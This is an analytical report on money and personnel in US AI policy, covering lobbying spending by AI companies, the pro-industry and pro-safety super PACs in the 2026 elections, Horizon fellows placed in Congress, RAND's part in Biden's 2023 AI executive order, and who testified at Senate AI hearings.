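Lobbying totals for the specialised AI companies vary by source. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), an Albanian news report, puts their third quarter at nearly $6 million. The higher totals may count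 some fees twice, because outside lobbying firms report the fees they receive and their clients include those fees in their own totals. Both sets of figures show the three companies' spending rising quickly.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives a much larger figure, almost $130 million paid to lobbyists in 2025 for work related to AI. Microsoft, Meta and Google led that spending too.

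Neither Issue One nor POGO includes safety nonprofits, so their counts cannot be used to calculate a ratio between the two sides. As a rough comparison, the Future of Life Institute spent about $21 million on everything other than grants from 2022 through 2024. The organisations in the table spent slightly more than that on federal lobbying in three months, although only part of that lobbying concerned AI.

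Anthropic complicates the comparison because safety advocates would welcome some of its lobbying. It spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, against OpenAI's $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). By June it had spent more than in all of 2025. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the subjects Anthropic lobbied on. Even if all of Anthropic's lobbying counted as safety advocacy, it would be only 9% of the second-quarter total in the table.

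Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". The lobbying totals partly support his claim, since the biggest spenders are companies that would be subject to regulation. Anthropic's spending is an exception, and the election figures contradict the claim.

### The four election groups

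The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single federal AI law that would override state laws. It supports Democrats through a second super PAC, Think Big, and Republicans through a third, American Mission. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes how the group's early advantage shrank. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, Conway was said to regret giving, and the super PAC reported no new donations from July to September.

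Estimates of what the network raised differ by about $50 million. WYSU (2026) reported that OpenSecrets, which compiles federal filings, put the total at more than $75 million in June. Guardrails Alliance (2026), which campaigns against the network, puts it at $125.5 million. The higher figure may include pledges, which donors can withdraw, as Brockman did. Much of the money went unspent. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported $31 million on hand in July, The Intercept found $34 million across the whole network in late October, and more than $20 million remained after the election.

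Public First is the main network on the safety side. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, helps lead it, and it supports Democrats through Jobs and Democracy and Republicans through Defending Our Values. Anthropic gave the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, $40 million in two equal gifts, one announced in February and the other made in late July (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

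Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, are closer to the Democratic Party. Technology workers and teachers' unions fund Guardrails Alliance. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, runs Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, calls the two groups "AI populists". She says they think the main problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself, and they want to make the industry's money a liability for politicians who take it. By mid-October, Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported, and Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million in spending.

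### Which side Anthropic's money is on

AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on federal races by 6 November 2026, according to a Transformer tracker cited by Gage. The tracker assigns $27.9 million to "pro-innovation" groups, chiefly Leading the Future, and $44.4 million to "pro-safety" groups. Transformer's dependence on Coefficient Giving matters more for how it labels the groups than for the sums, because anyone can check the underlying filings.

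In June, the same tracker already showed the safety side ahead, with nearly $28 million to the industry side's $22 million (Fortune, 2026). The safety side then added about $16 million, while the industry side added about $6 million. The totals are not exact. In mid-October, Hashim and Irwin put spending by Leading the Future and its affiliates at $28.4 million, slightly more than the tracker showed for the entire industry side three weeks later.

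The safety side's total depends on which groups count as safety advocates. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together account for roughly $5.2 million of it, based on their October figures. If these two groups are concerned about corporate power rather than catastrophe, they are not the safety advocates that critics of "doomers" have in mind. Excluding them leaves $39.2 million, still 1.4 times what the industry side spent.

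Anthropic's money matters far more. Moving $8.25 million, less than a fifth of the safety total, from the safety column to the industry column would make the two sides equal. Anthropic's gifts were mixed with other donations in the nonprofit's accounts, so nobody outside Public First can trace each dollar. But Anthropic gave almost five times the $8.25 million, and Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to its super PAC in the second quarter alone. Anthropic's share of the spending was therefore probably large enough to put the industry ahead if it counts as industry money. The table shows how far the balance could move, with the populist groups kept separate after the first row.

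| How the $72.3 million is counted | Industry | Safety | Populist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer's two sides | $27.9 million | $44.4 million | (in safety) |
| Populist groups separate | $27.9 million | $39.2 million | $5.2 million |
| Half of the safety money treated as Anthropic's, and as industry | $47.5 million | $19.6 million | $5.2 million |
| All of the safety money treated this way | $67.1 million | $0 | $5.2 million |

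The last row is an extreme case. Other people also funded the safety campaigns, including Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, and employees of OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

Campaign Legal Center, which works for stricter campaign finance laws, treats Anthropic as part of the industry in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). It includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Andreessen, Horowitz and others in a small group of "Big AI" donors who gave over $180 million before the midterms. They all profit from AI and want a say in the rules. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat whom Earle quotes, repeats the charge that companies gain from regulation because it holds back their competitors.

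Anthropic's money nevertheless supported candidates who favored binding rules, while Leading the Future's mostly did not. Classifying donors by employer would also put OpenAI's staff on the same side as Brockman, even though some of them paid to defeat his candidates. Classifying the spending by its aim is more useful for judging whether safety advocates have too much influence, because critics object to the policies the money promotes. By that measure, the safety side had more money in federal races. The donor's identity matters more for the separate charge that AI companies write their own rules, and in that case Anthropic belongs with the companies.

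The $72.3 million covers only federal races. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) found that technology interests had spent tens of millions of dollars on California races that could affect AI regulation and data centres. The online tracker listed $65 million in two Meta committees, one of them for California, that were dormant at the time. The safety side's federal lead was $16.5 million, so a count that included the states might well put the industry ahead, even without any relabelling.

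### Who won and who lost

Most candidates backed by AI money won their primaries. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, partway through the season 25 of the 28 candidates supported by Leading the Future had won, two had not yet faced voters, and one, Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois, had lost. Public First Action had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Alex Bores of New York had lost.

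Some of these victories came in safe seats, where the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress. Leading the Future spent $1.1 million on Houston Gaines and Jim Kingston, two Georgia Republicans running in safely Republican seats, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026). Money may have more effect in such primaries, where many voters know little about the candidates. But donors also like to support probable winners, who will remember the help once in office, so a high success rate can reflect good forecasting.

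The two main networks spent the most on the Bores race, $21.3 million out of $50.7 million in all the primaries, according to The Intercept's analysis. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million to oppose Bores, which implies that about $13 million supported him, though Earle puts the Anthropic-affiliated effort at $10 million. Although more of the money supported Bores than opposed him, he lost to Micah Lasher. Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the industry defeated a prominent advocate of regulation but did not get an opponent of it in his place. In an interview with The Intercept, Bores took some comfort from the attention the spending had drawn to AI.

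The general election went badly for Leading the Future. Gage's guide lists the main results by network:

- **Leading the Future** lost the three competitive races it chose, with Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. It won in safe seats and with Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat.
- **Public First** won with the Democrats Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California. Four of its Republicans lost, in Texas (two), Alabama and Florida, while Senator Pete Ricketts won in Nebraska.
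- **Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance** saw every candidate they opposed in the general election lose. The total is often given as eleven, but Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was a target of both, so there were ten people.

Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

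Party explains these results better than AI money does. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) calculated the share of each group's outside spending that supported a winner or opposed a loser. It was 91% and 100% for the main Democratic groups in House and Senate races, and 4% and 3% for their Republican counterparts. MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, spent $471 million during the year, yet the *New York Times*, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump’s Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026), described the results as "landslide Republican losses". Nine of the ten candidates whom the populist groups opposed were Republicans, so most would probably have struggled even without that opposition.

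One Florida race helps separate the effect of party from that of position on AI. The industry group Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Moskowitz, and the safety group Public First supported his Republican opponent, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won. A single race proves little, but the result is consistent with the national swing toward Democrats. If voters were simply rewarding the safety side, Singer would have won.

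The Democratic swing is a weaker explanation for two other results. San Francisco would have sent a Democrat to Congress in any year, so Wiener did not need the swing to win. But he was already a well-known state senator and had written AI safety legislation long before Public First gave $3 million in October to a super PAC supporting him. Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, lost after Guardrails Alliance opposed him. His defeat is harder to attribute to the swing, but it may have had local causes.

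AI money was also a small part of the campaign. PaidForPolitics counted about $4 billion in outside spending on House and Senate races that had been called, including primaries, and the $72.3 million in AI money was less than 2% of that. One cryptocurrency super PAC, Defend American Jobs, spent as much on the general election as all the AI groups spent on the whole season. The side with more outside money won 230 of the 332 two-candidate races in the count, but this does not show that money decides elections, because donors often give most to candidates who are already ahead.

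Many voters who saw the advertisements would not have known that they had any connection to AI. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative outlet Bellingcat in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Think Big praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while another advertisement funded by an AI super PAC called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". A vote for either candidate therefore does not show what the voter thought of AI regulation.

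Local ballot measures show voters' views of the industry more clearly, because people vote directly on a question about it. Data centres lost 40 of 41 such votes across ten states. The safety groups may therefore have been spending on elections where voters had already turned against the industry, though the ballot measures were about local data centres, not the risk of extinction.

Election results also do not show whether Leading the Future has had its original intended effect. Hashim wrote at its launch that the aim was to spend so much that politicians would be afraid to regulate AI. That strategy can succeed without winning a competitive seat if lawmakers drop a bill because they fear a well-funded opponent. It can also fail with candidates the network supports, such as Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act on whom it spent $200,000. To measure deterrence,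 researchers would have to compare how lawmakers acted before and after they became possible targets, which spending reports do not show.

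## Staff placed in government and the networks behind them

A fellow on loan to a Senate office may help draft a bill, while a lobbyist has to persuade the people who draft it. The largest funder of AI safety work has helped pay for such fellows since 2022. It has also supported a think tank that contributed to President Biden's main executive order on AI. Reporters have documented these ties in detail but have found out much less about what the people in these posts changed.

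### Horizon's fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit that trains specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies and pays them to work in Washington for up to two years. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets an outside organisation lend someone to the government and keep paying their salary. Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had "effectively created" Horizon the year before and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows.

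More than a dozen fellows were then working in Washington. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, whom the majority leader relied on for AI legislation, each had one. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed requiring companies to get a licence to build advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, three federal departments and several think tanks.

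Tim Stretton of the watchdog POGO told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, replied that the programme pursues no policy goals, does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and does not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. In a planning document from August 2022, it had welcomed candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but it also valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. This suggests a preference in early recruitment rather than a test of belief.

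Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides. Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI, and the Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on a semiconductor and science law. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Offices have a reason to play down outside help, and Open Philanthropy had said on its website that applicants should expect to draft legislation. Photographs showed two of the fellows inside a closed Senate forum on AI that September. The fellows clearly had access, but Politico did not identify any clause that a fellow had written.

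In 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, although 70% of effective altruists lean left, according to a 2024 survey that Forlini and Nolan cite. The conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows. The Examiner also found that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original grant.

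Horizon told the Examiner that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum" and that the host organisations decide what fellows work on. A person close to the institute said some fellows doubt effective altruist ideas, and several have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments. Nobody appears to have surveyed all the fellows.

Horizon has grown a good deal since these reports. Its call for 2027 applicants, posted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), describes a community of more than 100 other fellows and alumni. Rutgers lists salaries from $78,000 to over $190,000 and ten weeks of part-time training. A newer programme, the Career Accelerator, offers advice and grants of up to $100,000 to help people move into AI policy. Horizon planned to serve 100 to 150 people a year through it, according to an early 2026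 job advertisement, the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*.

Horizon has also sought allies on the right. It organised an August 2026 workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, and promised meetings with the administration's AI policy staff (La Follette School, *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop*, 2026). The previous year's workshop had 42 participants.

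Horizon wrote in its review of 2025 that its programmes had "made possible" more than 150 people's moves into technology policy, as quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service — Fellows Placed*. This implies that those people would not have made the moves without Horizon, but they often had rare skills, and some would have found policy jobs anyway. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, offers some support for Horizon's claim. The fellows its researchers interviewed said that Horizon had affected their decision to enter public service, and everyone who had finished a fellowship by then had stayed in policy or public service work.

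### How many other people do this work

Congress employs well over 10,000 people in members' offices and committees, many of them outside Washington. The fifteen fellows in the Examiner's count are roughly one in a thousand of these, but most congressional staff never work on AI, so that share may understate the fellows' importance. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign*, reported for Transformer that apparently no House member directly employed anyone to work only on AI. In a typical office, one aide covers AI along with several other subjects and depends on committee staff for technical knowledge. A fellow who knows the field well could quickly become the person everyone in such an office asks about AI.

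Horizon is one of several sources of government staff. TechCongress, a nonprofit that has sent technologists to Congress for years, placed 15 in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*. It divides its fellows equally between the parties. The federal government also recruits people. Government Executive's *GSA announces 11 new Presidential Innovation Fellows to focus on AI* (2024) described a group who joined for a year from private companies and other organisations. Federal agencies had hired 150 people into AI roles by April 2024, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*.

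| Group | People | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellows, as the Examiner counted them in 2025 | 15 | Congress |
| TechCongress fellows, 2026 | 15 | Congress |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows for AI, June 2024 | 11 | Federal agencies |
| Federal AI hires to April 2024 | 150 | Federal agencies |

These counts are only roughly comparable. Horizon's count may cover several years, and TechCongress fellows also advise on subjects such as privacy and energy. Scientific societies send fellows too, sometimes with industry money. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed in the Senate.

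Nobody can count all the federal staff on loan from outside organizations, because agencies need not report these assignments to the government's personnel office. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, opened an inquiry into the assignments in July 2024. He pointed out that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had used the law that allows these assignments to fund associates' posts in the White House science office. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and is a critic of Open Philanthropy, described its network to Politico as "the same playbook". An objection to the practice itself would apply to Schmidt as well as to Open Philanthropy.

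People also move directly between government and AI companies. Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board in February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team* found that most of Biden's senior AI officials went to universities and think tanks, and some joined the industry. Without a count of all such moves, these individual cases cannot show whether safety advocates or companies have more former colleagues in office.

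### RAND and the 2023 executive order

The best evidence that this network shaped a policy concerns RAND, a research organisation that has advised the US government since the 1940s. Jason Matheny, its chief executive in 2023, had founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy. He then worked on technology policy in Biden's White House before leading RAND. Open Philanthropy made at least four gifts to RAND while he led it.

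| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Risks from advanced AI |
| May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology, under the AI risk programme |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | Policy training and a research fund |

The first two amounts come from Politico, the third from Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* and the last from Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024*. Critics' totals differ because they include different gifts. Cruz's figure of $16 million matches the total of the two AI gifts in 2023. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* puts the total at $25 million, close to the $26 million for all three gifts that year.

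RAND is too large for Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts to have supported most of its work. In ChinaTalk's *RAND's Matheny on AI x-risk and Bureaucracy*, Matheny put its staff at about 2,000, so the gifts came to roughly $13,000 per employee. But Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend the money, which made it more useful to him than an equal sum tied to a government contract.

On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had also worked in Biden's White House, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of a network of policy groups. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the plan was not final. In September Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee. In October, according to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told colleagues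 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action expected within a week.

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, which directed agencies to take more than 100 actions. Section 4, on safety and security, directed the government's standards institute to develop safety standards and required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. Politico later reported that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4. Cruz relied on that report in a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), and added that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony. RAND said that it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, and that Matheny himself had no role in writing the order.

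If officials copied RAND's drafts, RAND changed at least the order's wording. It is harder to tell whether RAND changed the policy. The six matches are a case of preference attainment, and Alstott testified only six weeks before the signing, when he may already have known what the White House planned. Leading AI companies had also promised the White House in July to test their models and share information about risks, so the main ideas were already in circulation. The order required reports rather than the licences Alstott had proposed in April.

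The donor's influence is even less direct. A RAND spokesman said that strict guidelines prevent funders from influencing its conclusions. The $10.5 million also arrived in the month the order was signed, probably too late to pay for much of the drafting. Open Philanthropy belonged to no company, though Cruz called it the "charitable arm" of AI companies. Its main donors did have a stake in Anthropic, and in September 2023 Matheny had joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

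### Appointments to the safety institutes

The Biden administration also created a US AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. In April 2024 the administration named Paul Christiano, who had led AI alignment research at OpenAI, as the institute's head of AI safety. The Federalist's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) called him a leader of effective altruism and treated the appointment as a sign of ideological capture. The Daily Beast's article reproduced a post saying he believes there is a 50% chance of doom once AI reaches human level.

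This position carried more power than a fellowship, because an official who designs the tests can affect what the government looks for. But that power was limited, because the institute relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. The government had few candidates for such a job, and most people who knew how to test advanced models for dangerous behaviour had worked at the AI companies or in the small field that safety donors support.

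Under Trump, the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and links to that field became a disadvantage. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as its director. The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the paperwork, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Fall resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

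By November the center had another new name, an acting head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Any influence safety advocates had gained through the institute depended on a president who wanted their help.

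The field had a stronger position in Britain. Politico wrote in 2023 that researchers close to effective altruism "largely dominate" the country's efforts to regulate advanced AI, but its article named none of them. In June that year the government had chosen Ian Hogarth, an investor who had warned in the *Financial Times* of a race towards "God-like AI", to chair the taskforce that became the UK's AI Safety Institute. Three of the seven members of the taskforce's first advisory board came from national security. The board's two AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Christiano, both took the risk of losing control of AI seriously, so advocates supplied much of its technical expertise but were a minority of its members.

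### How a network map is built

Critics often present such ties as a map of the movement, in which each person or organisation is a point and each grant, job, investment or board seat is a link. Software can then calculate how central each point is. A point's "degree" is the number of links it has. Its "betweenness" is the share of shortest routes between other points that pass through it, and a point with a high score may be a go-between.

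Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported enough ties for a small example of a network. Open Philanthropy funded the research group Rethink Priorities, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and Rethink Priorities funded the new Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. This gives five organisations and four links. Open Philanthropy has three links (a degree of three), Rethink Priorities has two, and the others have one each. Open Philanthropy also lies on the path between five of the six pairs of other organisations, compared with three of six for Rethink Priorities.

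Two other groups in the article, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, do not appear on this map. The founder of the first said he was funding it himself, and the second had anonymous donors. A researcher who counts biographies can still link them, because both founders had helped set up effective altruist student groups years before. If the researcher then adds effective altruism as a point on the map, nearly everyone connects to it and it becomes the centre. These links reflect past involvement, and one of the founders had since tried to distance himself from the movement.

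Many network maps leave out the funder and link every pair of organisations that share one. A funder with 20 grantees then produces 190 links, even if none of the grantees have ever spoken to each other. If Coefficient's 226 AI safety grants of 2025 had all gone to different organisations, the same method would produce 25,425 links. The map would look like a dense conspiracy, even though the links would show only that the organisations had a donor in common.

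In Matsakis's example, linking organizations that share a funder connects Rethink Priorities, the Center for AI Safety and CNAS, although she reports no contact between them. It also omits the only working relationship in her article, between the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and CNAS, which a source said were coordinating. Keeping the funder on the map removes the need to link grantees directly, so 20 grantees add only 20 links. Another option is to divide the weight of each shared-funder link by the number of other grantees. With 20 grantees, each link then counts as one nineteenth, and each grantee's links add up to one.

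Matheny has had roles at CSET, the White House, RAND, Horizon and Anthropic's oversight trust. A map linking every pair of these institutions would have ten links from one person's career. One would connect the White House to Anthropic, though he left government in June 2022 and joined the trust 15 months later. A useful map would give each link a date, a direction and a type. The type matters because Politico reported links that included a grant, a marriage and a former shared flat, which are very different reasons to expect two people to cooperate.

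Anyone mapping these networks will also find Open Philanthropy at the centre if they start from its grants, or Schmidt if they start from his associates. People who are close together on a map don't always agree. In 2023 Alstott at RAND and Paul Scharre at CNAS, whose organisations both had Open Philanthropy money, favoured licensing advanced AI. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, a company Moskovitz had invested in, opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

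### How the community keeps itself going

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, studied how this community forms and spreads its ideas. In a 2024 paper they called it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The term comes from political science, where it helps explain why officials facing an unfamiliar problem may rely on a small circle of experts. That explanation fits Washington in 2023, when both Horizon and its critics said government lacked people who understood AI.

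Ahmed and her colleagues examined places where the community's members meet and work, and described four mechanisms:

- **Online community-building**, through web forums where members debate ideas and through career advisers who steer people towards jobs in the field
- **Forecasting**, in which members estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be
- **Research papers** on AI safety, which members share and discuss on the same forums
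- **Prize competitions**, which pay for work on questions that the organisers choose

The four reinforce one another. The researchers imagine a computer science student who joins a campus reading group, follows the forums, takes a job at an AI company and reads safety papers posted there in her spare time. At each step she meets people who share the same assumptions, and eventually she may help to train newcomers or advise officials. This is a better explanation than instructions from a funder for why fellows from one background might hold similar views.

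The study's design cannot show how much this matters. It describes one community and deliberately leaves out parallel ones, including the AI ethics researchers who criticise it. Those researchers also have conferences, mailing lists, fellowships and shared assumptions, so without a comparison nobody can tell whether the safety community is unusually closed. The authors chose sites where members were active, so they learned more about committed members than about people who read the forums and left unconvinced. They wrote that the spread of members through companies, universities and policy organisations "ensures their continued input" into debate. That claim is about access rather than influence, and the removal of Burns two years later suggests that even access was less secure than they thought.

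### From placed to influenced

A placement counts as influence only if the fellow changed something that another capable aide in the same job would have left alone. The change might be to a clause in a bill, the decision to introduce the bill, or how much time a senator spends on catastrophic risk instead of discrimination. If a fellow corrects a technical definition that any specialist would have corrected, that shows the office needed expertise, but not that the safety movement influenced the policy.

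Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. He had hosted a Horizon fellow, and many effective altruists favour limits on chip exports to China. The Washington Examiner asked his office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no answer. National security hawks also want these limits, and Banks was already one. He could have introduced the bill without a fellow, or he could have sought one because he was already interested in the subject.

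Benjamin Buchanan had far more authority than any fellow. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny used the 1970 personnel law to bring Buchanan from CSET into the White House, where he became a chief architect of limits on chip exports. Buchanan very probably influenced that policy, but that does not show that his university centre's donor did. Georgetown University kept paying his salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, and Buchanan said he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

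Comparing offices with and without fellows would help separate a fellow's effect from an office's existing interests. Suppose offices with fellows went from one AI bill a year to three, while similar offices without fellows went from one to two. The estimated effect would be one more bill a year, because the offices without fellows also became more active. Offices that asked for a fellow and didn't get one would make the best comparison, since they had shown the same interest. Horizon probably has a list of these offices. Researchers would also have to read the bills, because a fellow might change what an office proposes without changing how many bills it introduces.

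Dated drafts, comments and emails could show who proposed a clause and whether anyone had suggested it before. These are much easier to get from agencies than from Congress, which is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. The public generally cannot request records from Biden's White House until January 2030, five years after he left office. In 2024, Cruz asked RAND to explain its part in the executive order and to list relevant meetings (Benton Institute, *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role*, 2024). RAND could answer much of the question sooner by publishing the dated drafts it sent to the White House, so that they could be compared with the final order.

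## Who is heard in hearings and public consultations

A fellow's work in a congressional office rarely leaves a public trace, but Congress publishes the names of its witnesses, and agencies often publish the comments they receive. Researchers use these records to measure access. In most of their counts, companies and their associations appear much more often than safety advocates. The advocates' share is highest at sessions about extreme risk, and it depends heavily on whether researchers classify witnesses by employer or by opinion.

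### Who picks the witnesses

Hearing records list each witness's affiliation, so anyone can check a researcher's count. One large collection, *C-QUERI* (2025), covers 16,130 congressional hearings and 69,149 witnesses over 20 years. It stops in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it has no data on who has testified about AI since then.

A committee's majority party chooses most of the witnesses, and the minority usually gets one. The House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025) lists the president of the Consumer Technology Association, an economist from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, and Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution as the three witnesses for a September 2025 hearing on AI, with Turner Lee marked as the "Minority Witness". If Democrats had controlled the House, they would probably have chosen most of the witnesses,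 even if every group involved had the same money and skill.

*CoCoHD* (2024), another dataset of transcripts, notes that parties also use hearings to advance their agendas. A chair may therefore prefer witnesses who agree with her.

### The Senate's first hearings on AI oversight

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people testified, over 15 hours. Leach sorted them by affiliation and grouped passages of their testimony, each one to six lines long, by theme, looking for ideas about technology that serve the industry's interests. Three came up often: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead so that American values prevail.

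Leach concludes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and that senators took up the industry's ideas. The evidence for the second claim is weaker than it looks. For example, Leach pairs a remark by Nvidia's William Dally that the AI genie was out of the bottle with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same metaphor, but Booker used it at the first hearing, before Dally testified at the third. The paper also gives representative quotations rather than counts, so it cannot show how much of the 15 hours each theme took up.

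Industry's share of the witnesses depends on how they are labelled. In the text, Leach counts ten of sixteen participants as industry, but the appendix lists all 21 witnesses, with eleven labelled at least partly as technology industry and two more as formerly in it. The eleven include Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Nine of the 21 worked for a technology company when they testified. Of the other twelve, seven worked at universities, three represented the news media, one was a state official and one, William Saunders, had left OpenAI.

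Sorting the same people by their stated views gives a different picture. At least seven had publicly treated catastrophe or loss of control as a serious possibility:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction.
- Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed both that statement and the letter asking for a pause.
- Marcus signed the pause letter, though he worries more about unreliable present systems.
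- Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the senators that advanced AI might lead to extinction.
- Saunders signed a 2024 letter in which former employees of AI companies warned about loss of control.

Brad Smith of Microsoft, who wanted emergency brakes on AI that runs critical infrastructure, is a borderline case and is not counted. Altman and Amodei appear in both right-hand columns below.

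| Hearing | Witnesses | Worked for a technology company | Had warned of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Principles for regulation | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Legislating on AI | 3 | 2 | 0 |
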